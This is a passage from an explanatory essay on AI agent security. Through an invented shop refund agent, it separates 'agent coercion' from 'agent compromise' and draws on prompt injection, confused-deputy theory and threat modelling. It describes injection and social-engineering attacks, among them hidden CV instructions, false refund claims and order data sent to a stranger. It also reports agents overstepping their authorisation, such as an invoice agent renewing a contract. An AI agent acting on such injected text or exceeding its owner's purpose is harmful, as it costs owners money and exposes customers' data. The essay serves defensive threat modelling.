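# Agent coercion and agent compromise: threat modelling for the misuse of an AI agent's intended capabilities

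## How an AI agent acts and what a threat model is

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it call tools in a loop until a task is done. The tools may search a database, run a command, send an email or move money. The person or organisation that deploys the agent is its owner. The agent acts on the owner's authority, so a refund it issues counts as a refund from the owner.

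An attacker can turn an agent against its owner in two ways. In agent compromise, the attacker breaks or steals a part of the agent, such as a tool or a password. In agent coercion, the attacker leaves every part intact and uses text to steer the agent into an action that it is allowed to take but that its owner did not want. "Agent coercion" is a working label, not yet a standard term. The difference between the two depends on how an agent turns text into action and which parts of the system can block an action.

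### The agent loop

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes each output (for instance by calling a function that the model selected) and includes the result in the next prompt. The ordinary software that does this work around the model is called the harness. The model itself only takes in text and produces text, so to open a file or make a payment, it has to write a request for the harness to do so.

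Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes one real harness in detail, the one inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Suppose a developer asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. One turn then runs roughly like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from a list of items: general instructions, definitions of the tools that the model may request, a description of the limits on file and network access, any standing instructions from the developer, a note of the current folder, and finally the request itself. Messages in the prompt carry a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority), which indicates how much weight the content should have.
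2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here it requests a command that prints the README.
3. The harness runs the command and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, which requests the next tool call, perhaps an edit to the file. The cycle repeats until the model returns an ordinary message, such as a note that the diagram is in place, and control goes back to the developer.

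A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, and the next turn starts with the history of the last. The harness replaces this text with a shorter list of items representing the conversation so far only when it grows past a threshold. The contents of the README, whoever wrote them, are therefore in the same prompt as the developer's request and can affect every later step. Many applications also fetch material before the model runs. NIST describes systems that fill the prompt at run time with documents or web pages relevant to the user's query.

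### Permission and purpose

An agent's permissions are what it is technically able and allowed to do: its tools, credentials and access rights. Several parts of the system enforce them. The harness determines which tools the agent has. A sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, limits which files and network addresses those commands can reach. The service the agent calls also applies its own rules. For example, a payment system may reject a transfer above a threshold. These controls may not cover every tool. The Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and tools from outside servers have to supply their own guardrails. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, warns that a harness does not by itself isolate anything.

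These controls can be ordinary programs, which apply the same rules whatever text the prompt contains. Codex also puts a description of its sandbox in the prompt to guide the model toward useful requests, but the description doesn't enforce the sandbox's limits. If the model still requests a forbidden write, the sandbox has to block it.

An agent's purpose is what its owner wants it to use its permissions for, and is usually narrower than those permissions. It usually exists only as prose, which the owner writes into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. NIST describes the system prompt as a natural-language account of what the application is for, and gives an example that tells the model it is a helpful financial assistant. In a typical deployment, no program checks tool calls against a sentence like that. Only the model takes the sentence into account,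 and it generally acts in line with it.

OpenAI's guide gives an example that involves no attacker. A company's invoice-processing agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and it tries to renew the subscription so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount within the limit, so every component allows the payment. But renewing means entering a contract, which is outside the purpose the company gave the agent.

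Owners can turn part of an agent's purpose into permissions. The guide describes credentials that the system issues for a single task and that include the permitted scope. An approval step for new commitments would have caught the renewal. It is less clear how far this approach can go. A payment service can easily compare $120 with $150, but to check that a customer deserves a refund, it would need to know the facts of the case and judge them, which is the work the owner deployed the agent to do.

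### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model reads, so that the model acts on them as if they came from someone entitled to give them. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the problem has been so hard to fix by comparing it with SQL injection. In that older attack, someone types database commands into a web form and a careless application runs them. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the form's contents as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because they predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data in that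 text.

Role labels like those in Codex make an attack harder, as does training a model to favour higher-ranked text. According to David C, such measures impose a distinction between "instruction" and "data" on a technology that does not separate them, so they do not create a boundary. NIST likewise concludes that current mitigations do not fully protect against every attack technique.

In a mild example from David C, a recruiter's software uses a model to score each CV against the requirements of a job. One candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve the application, and the model follows it. This is *indirect* prompt injection, because the candidate never used the recruiter's system and the instruction arrived in a document, as it could in an email or web page. It would be *direct* prompt injection if the candidate had typed the same line into a screening chatbot.

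NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In the direct form, the attacker is the system's primary user. In the indirect form, the attacker is a third party who controls something the system will read, and the primary user is often the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. This excludes the direct form, so two reports on "prompt injection" may cover different kinds of attack. NIST uses "jailbreak" for a direct attack meant to get round restrictions on a model's output, typically to obtain material the model would otherwise refuse to produce.

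A successful prompt injection makes a chatbot produce bad text, but it can make an agent issue a tool call, which the harness will run. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers and found that prompt injection and the hijacking of agents through their tools still dominate research on agent security.

Steering is a broader term than prompt injection. It covers any change in an agent's choice of actions caused by content the agent reads. The content need not include an instruction, since a plausible false statement can be enough. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks seen in practice increasingly resemble social engineering (manipulating people through invented context and misplaced trust) more than blunt commands.

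### Vulnerabilities, exploits and trust boundaries

Security specialists do not agree on one definition of a vulnerability. NIST's glossary page *vulnerability* lists well over a dozen. The most frequent version is a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. A narrower entry covers only errors, flaws or mistakes in software that lead to unintended behaviour. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, from a long-established centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, covers any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", including those caused by design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems. An agent whose code works exactly as written but which acts on text from strangers may well have a vulnerability under CERT/CC's definition but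 not under NIST's narrower one.

An exploit is an input or technique that uses a vulnerability. According to CERT/CC, it lets the attacker perform actions that would not otherwise be available.

A trust boundary is a line on a system diagram. Course notes from the University of Minnesota describe it as a dashed outline around components that trust one another more than they trust anything outside. Where data crosses the line, the designer should ask what checks it. The notes also say that attacks often use a data flow in ways that are technically possible but that the designer did not intend, which is close to a description of coercion.

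The trust boundary is hard to draw in an agent. The UT Austin lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* put it at the model's context, the text the model receives, because trusted instructions and untrusted data meet there. In a conventional web application, a programmer can put a check between the form and the database because they are separate components, whereas an agent's model receives the owner's instructions and a stranger's email together in one input.

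### Threat models

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system and what its builders intend to do about it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines the activity as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". The representation is often a data-flow diagram, with boxes for components and arrows for the data that moves between them. Most modern practice follows four questions that the security consultant Adam Shostack developed between 2006 and 2014:

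- "What are we working on?" asks for a picture of the system, or of the part that the team is changing now.
- "What can go wrong?" asks for the threats to it.
- "What are we going to do about it?" asks for a response to each threat.
- "Did we do a good job?" asks the team to look back over the analysis.

In Shostack's book, as Packt's *How To Use This Book* reproduces it, the list of questions opened with "What are you building?", and many teams still use that wording. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, prefers "working on" because "building" leads a team to re-examine the whole system, including finished parts that are expensive to change. He keeps "What can go wrong?" deliberately loose so that people can contribute without specialist vocabulary. Structured aids such as STRIDE, a mnemonic for common types of threat, can help answer that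 question but aren't required.

A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by reducing a risk, removing it by redesigning the feature, transferring it to someone else or accepting it. A recorded decision not to build something also counts. The closing question covers whether the work was effective and worth the effort. In the Manifesto's version, the job only has to be "good enough". Shostack thinks this wording suits organisations that are just starting but takes attention away from the longer term.

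A list of components and data flows only partly answers the opening question for an agent. OpenAI's enterprise guide says a threat model should connect the task the owner authorised, the inputs that can influence the agent and the authority the agent can exercise. Of these, the authorised task is the most likely to be missing from a conventional diagram, because it is a sentence in a prompt, not a component or data flow.

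### The refund agent

The refund agent is an invented example. An online shop owns it and uses it for customer support, with these permissions:

- It reads 500 customer tickets a day.
- It can look up any order in the shop's records.
- It can refund up to $150 per order, to any payment method, without approval from a person.
- It can send email to any address.

Its purpose is to answer customers' questions about their own orders and to refund those orders when the shop's policy entitles the customer to the money.

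OpenAI's article on resisting prompt injection describes a similar situation. A support worker, human or AI, acts for an employer, can give out refunds and gift cards, and constantly deals with outsiders who may be lying. OpenAI writes that the employer "must trust that the agent gives refunds out for the right reasons".

In an ordinary ticket, a customer writes that a $40 teapot arrived cracked. The harness places the ticket in a prompt along with the shop's instructions and the list of tools. The model requests the order record, and the harness fetches it and appends it to the prompt. The record shows one teapot, priced at $40 and delivered two days ago. The model then requests a refund of $40 to the card that paid for the order. The payment service confirms that $40 is below $150 and sends the money. The model requests a confirmation email to the customer and returns a final message, and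 the harness moves on to the next ticket.

A program checked only one limit in that sequence, the $150 cap. The model decided everything else from the text in its prompt: that the teapot was cracked, that the policy covers breakages, that the money should go to the original card and that the email should go to the customer. The permissions allow any order, payment method and address, although the purpose covers only one customer's own order and money. The cap also applies per order, not per day, so if each of the 500 tickets ended in a single refund at the cap, the agent would pay out $75,000 a day without exceeding its permissions.

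## Compromise and coercion defined

An attacker who drew $75,000 a day out of the refund agent in permitted refunds would not need to break anything. Four questions about an incident separate this kind of attack from a break-in:

1. Is every component as the owner deployed it?
2. Was every action within the agent's permissions?
3. Did some action go against the agent's purpose?
4. Would that action have happened without the attacker's input?

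An attack is agent compromise if the answer to question 1 or question 2 is "no". It is agent coercion if the answers to the four questions, in order, are "yes", "yes", "yes" and "no". These working definitions suit an incident whose facts are already known. Someone watching a live system will rarely have all four answers.

### What the questions cover

The components are the model, the harness, the tools, the owner's written instructions and the credentials. A customer's ticket is not a component, because the owner deployed the agent to read it. A key or password stops being "as deployed" once an outsider has a copy, since the owner deployed it as a secret.

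To answer the permissions question, an investigator has to compare the action with the rule the owner configured, not with what the system allowed, because otherwise every successful action would count as permitted. A line in the system prompt that forbids refunds on sale goods is part of the agent's purpose, not its permissions, because no program enforces it. If a control blocks a forbidden action, there is no incident to classify. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats blocked actions the same way.

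*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines security as a relation between an action and its context, so a permitted action can still be wrong in a given situation. For example, an instruction to delete a particular file can have the same wording in a routine clean-up and in an attack. The two cases differ in who gave the instruction and whether deletion serves the user's task. Under this definition, an action is secure only if the agent is pursuing an authorised objective, the action serves that objective, the instruction comes from an authenticated source, and information flows only where permissions allow.

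The two requirements about objectives correspond roughly to the purpose question, and the requirement about information flow corresponds roughly to the permissions question. The four-question test does not require an authenticated source, because authentication is little help in the case of the refund agent, where an authenticated customer can still lie about a broken lamp.

The question about the attacker's input separates attacks from mistakes. The invoice agent's attempt to renew a subscription went against its purpose, but it was an error because no attacker was involved. Such errors seem to be common. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate varied with the harness as well as the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in one harness and 18.9% in another. Benchmark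 tasks are not a fair sample of everyday work, but if the everyday rate is anything like this, an investigator can't assume that a suspicious ticket caused the bad refund that followed it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, groups prompt injection and accumulated errors together as "misaligned agent actions" in its *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). This makes sense for a team deciding what to block, since a payment limit works whatever the cause. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise applies its requirements to prohibited actions regardless of cause. The cause matters more after an incident, when the owner has to decide whether to look for an attacker.

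Establishing the cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalises this comparison. It models an agent that works through a plan and, at each step, may pick an item from the content it holds. If the item parses as a tool call, the agent makes that call and postpones the planned step. A reference agent is identical except that its parser recognises nothing, so it makes only the planned calls. Any difference between the two comes from injected calls. This works well for commands, but a lie about a broken lamp contains no call to parse, so it would make no difference in this "one-call" model, one of three the paper uses.

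*AttriGuard* (2026), a defence that examines tool calls before they run, uses a looser comparison. It lets untrusted content supply evidence and parameters, and tests whether the user's task would still justify the call if the content had no further control over the agent. A lie is again difficult to handle because it reaches the agent as evidence.

For the refund agent, the useful comparison is with the ticket an honest customer would have sent. Suppose a ticket truthfully reports that a $40 teapot arrived cracked and falsely reports a broken $90 lamp. Deleting the whole ticket would remove both refunds, including the one the shop owes. Replacing it with an honest ticket would keep the $40 refund and remove the $90 one, so the lie caused only the $90 refund.

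### Three pairs on the refund agent

Each pair below compares a compromise with a coercion that does similar harm. In all six cases, the result goes against the shop's purpose and would not have happened without the attacker, so the table gives only the answers that differ.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Components as deployed? | Within permissions? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds with a stolen API key | The agent's key to the payment service | No | Yes, if each is $150 or less | Compromise |
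| Refund for a false claim | The text of a ticket | Yes | Yes | Coercion |
| One $1,500 refund through a tool bug | A request that the faulty limit check lets through | Yes | No | Compromise |
| Ten refunds of $150 | The text of one or more tickets | Yes | Yes | Coercion |
| Orders leaked by a tampered email tool | The tool's code | No | Yes | Compromise |
| Order sent to an address in a ticket | The text of a ticket | Yes | Yes | Coercion |

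A thief who has a copy of the agent's API key, the secret it uses to prove its identity to a service, can request refunds from the payment service directly, without involving the model. In the equivalent coercion case, a customer writes that an undamaged $90 lamp arrived broken. The model looks up the order, accepts the claim and requests the refund. The payment service may record the same amount under the same identity in both cases. The shop can stop the thief by cancelling the key, but the false claim involves no stolen key to cancel.

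The definition of coercion depends on which part of the system failed, not on the attacker's skill. Whether the attacker succeeds with a crude lie or an elaborate hidden instruction, an intact system has paid out money the shop didn't owe. The definition therefore includes plain refund fraud, in which a customer tells the agent a lie they could also tell a human support worker, though some readers will find that too broad. If a customer honestly misremembers an order, the refund is an error rather than coercion, because the customer is not an attacker.

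The second pair of examples costs the shop $1,500 either way. In the compromise, the refund tool has a fault that lets some requests escape the $150 limit. The shop deployed the tool with this fault, so every component is still as deployed, but the refund breaks the configured rule, which is enough to make it a compromise. This is true even if the attacker used a ticket to bring about the request. In the coercion, the agent refunds ten orders at $150 each, none of them eligible under the shop's policy, and the payment service correctly approves every one.

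This pair also shows that the owner partly decides where the line between coercion and compromise falls. Suppose the shop had set a daily limit of $1,000. Six refunds would total $900, and a working limit would block the seventh, which would bring the total to $1,050. If a fault let the seventh through, the incident would become a compromise from that refund on, even though the tickets and the model's behaviour had not changed.

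In the third pair, the tampered email tool sends a copy of each order confirmation to an outsider, though the model may have done everything correctly. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Microsoft's catalogue of agent failures by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, describes a similar attack as "tool compromise", in which someone edits a plugin so that documents meant for an outside service go to the attacker's domain. In the coercion, the email tool works as its developers intended. Someone submits a ticket asking the agent to send another customer's order details to an address given in the ticket. The agent looks up the order and sends it there, which its permissions allow even though it goes against the agent's purpose.

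All three coercions use the correct tool with the wrong details. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) distinguishes this from choosing the wrong tool, using a payments example. If a user asks to request $30 and the agent proposes a transfer out of the user's account, it has chosen the wrong tool. If the user did want a transfer but the agent proposes a recipient or amount the user never gave, only the parameters are wrong. A support agent issues refunds all day, so a refund to the wrong person looks much less odd in a log than a call to a tool it has never used. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tested a defence that alters a model's internal processing of tool results. The defence largely neutralised attacks that forced a call to a tool of the attacker's choice, but was only partly effective against attacker-chosen values in otherwise legitimate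 calls.

### Purpose is seldom written down

The purpose question is the weakest part of the definition because an investigator often has nothing definite to compare the action with. The shop's policy may allow customers to return damaged goods. A customer reports that a teapot meant as a present arrived intact in a crushed gift box, and the agent refunds it in full. Two managers could reasonably disagree about whether this refund was against the agent's purpose. If nobody settled the point beforehand, the owner can settle it afterwards in whichever way is convenient, and can label any payment the shop regrets an attack.

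*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that users can't specify every permission before a task starts, because new sub-goals appear along the way, and that fixed rules can't express many of the judgements involved. It describes two other ways to determine what an agent should be allowed to do. People can state their intent directly, through policies, approvals and the scope they give an agent, or a language model can infer it.

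*AgentTracer* (2026) builds a stand-in from the user's request. It breaks the task into steps and records the main operation and target that the user authorised for each one. Because requests usually state a goal and omit the details, it adds background knowledge about operations and the principle of least privilege (granting only the access a task needs). It then checks tool calls against the result. This seems well suited to a personal assistant, whose user is also its owner. It suits the refund agent badly, because the shop sets the agent's purpose but the request comes from the customer, who may be the attacker. If the customer is dishonest, a stand-in that accurately captures the request would authorise the fraud.

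For an agent that serves the public, then, the stand-in has to come from the owner. It can be a refund policy, a system prompt or a set of approval rules, if it existed before the incident. Such a document may still be a poor guide to what the owner wanted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that owners and users express these policies in "fuzzy natural language", and that enforcing a policy doesn't show that it captures what they intended. The paper treats checking whether a policy matches their intent as an open research problem.

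Where no document covers the case, an investigator can fall back on the norms of the setting. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) proposes contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the condition on which it may pass. The refund agent emailed a customer's purchase record to a stranger who had no connection to the purchase, and the customer had not agreed. Almost anyone would call that wrong without consulting the shop's written policy. The norms are less helpful for the crushed gift box, because shops differ in how generous they are.

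The definition is therefore clear for extreme cases but less so for those in between. Ten refunds to one stranger's card are easy to classify, but one generous refund after a persuasive letter is harder. Some of the harder cases have no correct answer until the owner decides what the agent is for.

### Why "coercion" is an awkward word

In ordinary speech and in philosophy, coercion works by threat. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Inter-Agent Influence*, their study of how AI agents influence one another. They define coercion as changing the target's incentives by threatening and imposing costs. They distinguish it from deception, which supplies false premises, and persuasion, which supplies arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning. They note that an AI agent may not experience harm, but it depends on tools and performance measures that another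 agent could threaten.

By these definitions, the false claim about the lamp is deception. A ticket would be coercive in the strict sense if the customer threatened to report the shop to a regulator unless the agent paid a refund the shop didn't owe. An instruction hidden in a CV fits none of the three categories neatly. It contains no argument or threat, and it is false only in that it is presented as coming from someone entitled to give orders.

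Smith and colleagues also found that threats were the least effective of the three methods. In three of their test settings, one agent sought approval for a proposal that deserved rejection, and a second agent reviewed it. When the first agent used the assigned method, deception raised approval by about 36 percentage points, persuasion by 18 and coercion by 15. Across all runs in which the researchers told the first agent to coerce, including those where it didn't comply, the gain was under 6 points. Reviewers never gave a threat as their reason for approving. All these gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the first agent could try again after a rejection, whereas the baseline runs stopped at the reviewer's first decision.

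Other words have problems of their own:

- "Deception" leaves out attacks that use a bare instruction or a carefully chosen true statement.
- "Manipulation" may be the most accurate everyday word, since it covers flattery, false urgency and selective truth. But security writers already use it for technical interference. The "agent flow manipulation" category in Microsoft's catalogue includes crafted prompts and tampering at the network level, which are on opposite sides of the line between coercion and compromise.
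- "Hijacking" suggests that the attacker has seized the whole agent. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI01 — Agent Goal Hijack*, a vendor's guide to an entry in a widely used list of agent risks, describes the result as a total loss of control. NHIMG's *Agentic hijacking*, a glossary entry, reserves the term for gradual steering over a conversation or workflow. A refund agent that pays one false claim and handles the other 499 tickets properly fits neither description.
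- "Duress" has the same problem as "coercion", because it also implies a threat. In law it may excuse the person who gave in, and an agent has no liability to excuse.

"Coercion" suits the outcome. A bank manager who opens the vault at gunpoint uses real keys on an undamaged lock and causes harm with the bank's own authority. A steered agent likewise causes harm with authority its owner gave it. However, the manager knows that something is wrong, while the agent typically processes the ticket like any other. The label is best read as describing the misuse of the owner's authority, whatever the method of influence.

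### How others use the terms

Some security specialists already use "coerce" in this loose sense. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a confused deputy (a program that is induced to use its authority on behalf of a less privileged party) as a system that "can be coerced", and warns that an attacker can coerce a system built on a language model into using its tools. Neither case involves a threat. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes agents steered by a malicious web page as "coerced into misusing" their access to user data.

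Others call the same events compromise. *AgentGuardian* (2026) describes an attacker who aims "to compromise the AI agent's functionality" by misusing its legitimate tools, and contrasts this with a direct attack on the agent as software. In Russinovich's study, the attacker controls only the content of tool results, not the system prompt or the tool definitions, yet a successful attack counts towards the "compromise rate". That rate mostly measures what the four-question test would class as coercion, so it isn't comparable with a count of breached systems. *The Permission Boundary Myth*, by Zenity, which sells agent security products, distinguishes carefully between "permitted" and "appropriate" actions. It describes a coding agent that reads a file of secrets and later sends the contents to an outside address. Each step is authorised, but it still calls the steered session "compromised".

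In the catalogue that Microsoft introduced in *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), Bryan and colleagues define agent compromise as the compromise of an existing agent, either with new attacker-controlled instructions or with an attacker-controlled model that breaks existing guardrails. In their example, an attacker's prompt changes an agent's instructions so that it rejects all future requests, and the next user gets a refusal. This is also agent compromise under the four-question test, because the owner's instructions are no longer as deployed.

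The two definitions differ when the attacker's instructions last for only one ticket. Microsoft's wording appears to count a ticket that orders one improper refund as compromise, whereas under the four questions it is coercion. Elsewhere in the catalogue, Bryan and colleagues come closer to coercion with "agent action abuse", in which the agent keeps its original intent and the attacker's is added to it. They list this as an effect that various failures can have rather than as a failure category.

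The current edition, version 2.0, narrows the gap. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), published in June, acknowledges that the original did not sufficiently separate the mechanism of compromise from the redirection of an agent's goal. One of its seven new categories is "goal hijacking", in which instructions that look like part of the legitimate task redirect the agent's final goal "without fully compromising the underlying agent". This is close to coercion but narrower, because it excludes cases like the false claim about the lamp, which changes the facts the agent works from but not its goal. Another new category, "agentic supply chain compromise", covers outside components, such as tool descriptions, that carry an attacker's instructions in plain language. If an attacker rewrites the description of a tool that the owner has already deployed,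 this also counts as compromise under the four questions, even though no program code has changed.

The closest published match for agent coercion is in *Coerced Execution*, an entry from NHIMG, which publishes on the identities of software and AI agents. Coerced execution occurs when a trusted program follows an attacker's instruction while keeping its formal identity and permissions. NHIMG's companion entry, *Coercion-Resistant Agent Governance*, also assumes legitimate permissions and manipulated intent. But coerced execution is broader than agent coercion. It covers ordinary scripts as well as agents, and one of its examples, a scheduled job whose configuration an attacker has altered, would count as compromise under the four questions. NHIMG names no originator for either term and acknowledges in both entries that definitions vary and no single standard governs them.

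## Is being open to steering a vulnerability?

In every case of coercion, the components are as the owner deployed them and each action is within the agent's permissions. It is tempting to go further and say that a coerced agent has no vulnerability at all, because the attacker has only misused a sound system. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Every component works as its designers intended.
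2. The owner was right to grant each permission that the attacker used.
3. Acting on text is what the model is for, and nobody knows how to stop it acting on the wrong text.
4. A vulnerability is a defect that someone could correct.

The claim about components is weak because a component can be "as deployed" and still be faulty. The refund tool, for example, already had the faulty limit check when the shop deployed it. A dispute over a compiler raised problems for the claim about permissions long before language models existed.

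### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, a short paper from 1988, describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into something the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler could write to files for two separate reasons:

- A user could name a file to receive debugging output, and the compiler would write the output there.
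- The compiler kept statistics on how people used the programming language, in a file inside SYSX. So that it could update this file, Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file in its home directory.

The company's billing records were also in SYSX, and ordinary users had no right to change them. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to put debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the request because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

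Hardy has trouble finding anyone to blame. The debugging feature is meant to write to the file that the user names. The compiler needed the licence to keep its statistics, and the operating system applied its rule correctly. Checking file names inside the compiler would not have been a good remedy. Users sometimes have good reasons to send output to another directory, and some may have legitimate access to SYSX. Banning the billing file's name would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to extend the ban for each new one. According to Hardy, the code that produced the output was correct when written and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence.

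The fault arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not tell the operating system which one to use for a particular file. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. But some programs needed more than two, and programs also needed authority over things other than files. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown until they took fourteen "and"s and "or"s to write down.

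Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and authorises whoever holds it to use that resource. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A user with no right to change the billing records would have no capability for them to give. The UT Austin lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe a modern Unix equivalent, in which the process that launches the compiler opens the debugging file with its own limited authority and passes the open file to the compiler.

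Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a security vendor, argues that capabilities are also the right tool for AI agents. They would help the refund agent if each ticket came with a capability for only that customer's orders and the card that paid for them. The agent could not then email one customer's order to another, even if a ticket contained instructions to do so, because it would have no access to the other order while it worked on that ticket. But a customer who lies about a broken lamp is asking for a refund on their own order, to their own card, so the agent would have a valid capability for the refund and the lie would still work.

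Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, explain why the older remedy covers only part of the problem. In traditional cases, it is unclear which principal (the person or organisation for whom a program acts) the deputy is serving, but with an agent, they argue, it is unclear what the principal intended. Both kinds of doubt seem to arise for the refund agent. A ticket that asks for someone else's order raises the traditional question of whose authority applies, which capabilities can settle. The lamp raises the question of intent, because the shop wants to refund only broken goods and no token can record whether this lamp is broken.

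So each permission can be reasonable on its own, and the set can still contain a flaw. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists this pattern among the kinds of mistake that can become vulnerabilities. The non-profit MITRE runs the catalogue with US government sponsorship. The entry *CWE-441*, which has "Confused Deputy" in its title, describes a product that forwards a request without preserving who originally made it, so that the request appears to come from the product.

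One of MITRE's examples is a computer chip that blocks its least trusted code from reading protected registers. That code instructs another part of the chip, which has access, to copy the registers' contents somewhere readable. The copy succeeds because the intermediary makes the request under its own identity. In the corrected version, the intermediary passes on the identity of the code that made the original request, and the chip refuses. The refund agent resembles the uncorrected chip because the payment service receives a request from the agent, with nothing to show that text from a stranger determined the payee.

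MITRE adds that forwarding requests is often legitimate, so the weakness becomes a vulnerability only under certain conditions. It also notes that the confused deputy is arguably fundamental to most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker, including buffer overflows and SQL injection, since the vulnerable program already has the authority to run code or open files. "The agent was allowed to do it" is therefore a weak defence, because the same is true of many programs whose vulnerabilities nobody disputes.

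### The case that models are inherently confusable

The premise that nobody can stop a model acting on the wrong text has better support. In the NCSC article of December 2025, the comparison with SQL injection is the start of a longer argument by David C:

1. SQL injection has the same underlying cause as cross-site scripting (which plants code in a web page) and buffer overflows. In all three, the system executes an attacker's data as instructions, and engineers can prevent this because the machine processes the two differently.
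2. A language model has no such difference to enforce, so it is "very possible" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.
3. Developers would do better to think of prompt injection as the exploitation of a confused deputy than as a form of code injection. But a classical confused deputy has a remedy, and a language model is "inherently confusable".
4. The remaining options are to make attacks less likely and to limit the damage. A designer should assume that the worst outcome is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

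David C also expects a wave of prompt injection attacks, similar to the earlier wave of SQL injection, if developers embed language models in most applications without designing for the risk. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when a large share of websites used databases and few had protected themselves. Defaults improved after about a decade of breaches.

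The strongest part of David C's argument is its description of how models process text. The prediction he draws from it is less certain. He mostly words it carefully, but he goes further when he argues that the risk "can't be mitigated". His argument is also limited to the model. An ordinary program outside the model can refuse a payment whatever the model outputs, and he recommends safeguards of that kind.

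Separating data from instructions has a further limit, which matters more for coercion than for prompt injection. Even if someone invented a model that never obeyed an instruction in a customer's ticket, it would still need to use the facts in the ticket, because a support agent that ignored what customers reported would be useless. Similarly, perfect separation would end the hidden-command attack on the recruiter's software, but candidates could still invent their qualifications.

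### Whether a vulnerability needs a fix

The premise that a vulnerability has to be correctable is the weakest of the four. CERT/CC's definition depends on whether someone can violate a security policy, not on whether a patch exists. David C calls prompt injection a "class of vulnerability" even though he doubts, in the same article, that anyone can eliminate it. On this view, an exploitable property that the defender cannot remove is still a vulnerability, because an attacker benefits from it either way. The lack of a patch only affects how the defender should respond.

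However, this reply can count too much as a vulnerability, because tickets are supposed to change what the refund agent does. If openness to text is itself a vulnerability, every useful agent and every human support worker has it, and a security team can no longer use the term to tell a dangerous deployment from a safe one.

In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability when it has a security impact, such as sending out the user's data or taking actions that the user did not intend. Prompt injection itself is "not necessarily a vulnerability", because any text in a model's input is there to influence the output, and in many cases outside influence does the user no harm.

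This seems the most workable position, because it applies the label "vulnerability" to the whole route from an outsider's text to a harmful action. An agent that summarises tickets for a human colleague, built on the same model as the refund agent, is just as easy to steer, but it can't send money to a stranger's card. An owner can also change the route.

### Authorisation that ignores what influenced the agent

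Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematic review of 104 papers, describe the fault as a mismatch between trust and authorisation. In older systems, people often trusted authorised programs to behave predictably. An agent's behaviour depends on what it has just read, so the same permission can be safe at one moment and dangerous at the next.

Their model has three main terms, belief, intention and permission, and describes an attack as a chain. For the false refund claim, it would go like this:

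1. The agent reads the ticket and forms a false belief, that the lamp arrived broken. The belief comes from a source that deserves little trust.
2. The belief leads to an intention to refund $90.
3. The payment service checks whether the agent may make a $90 refund. It may.
4. The money goes out.

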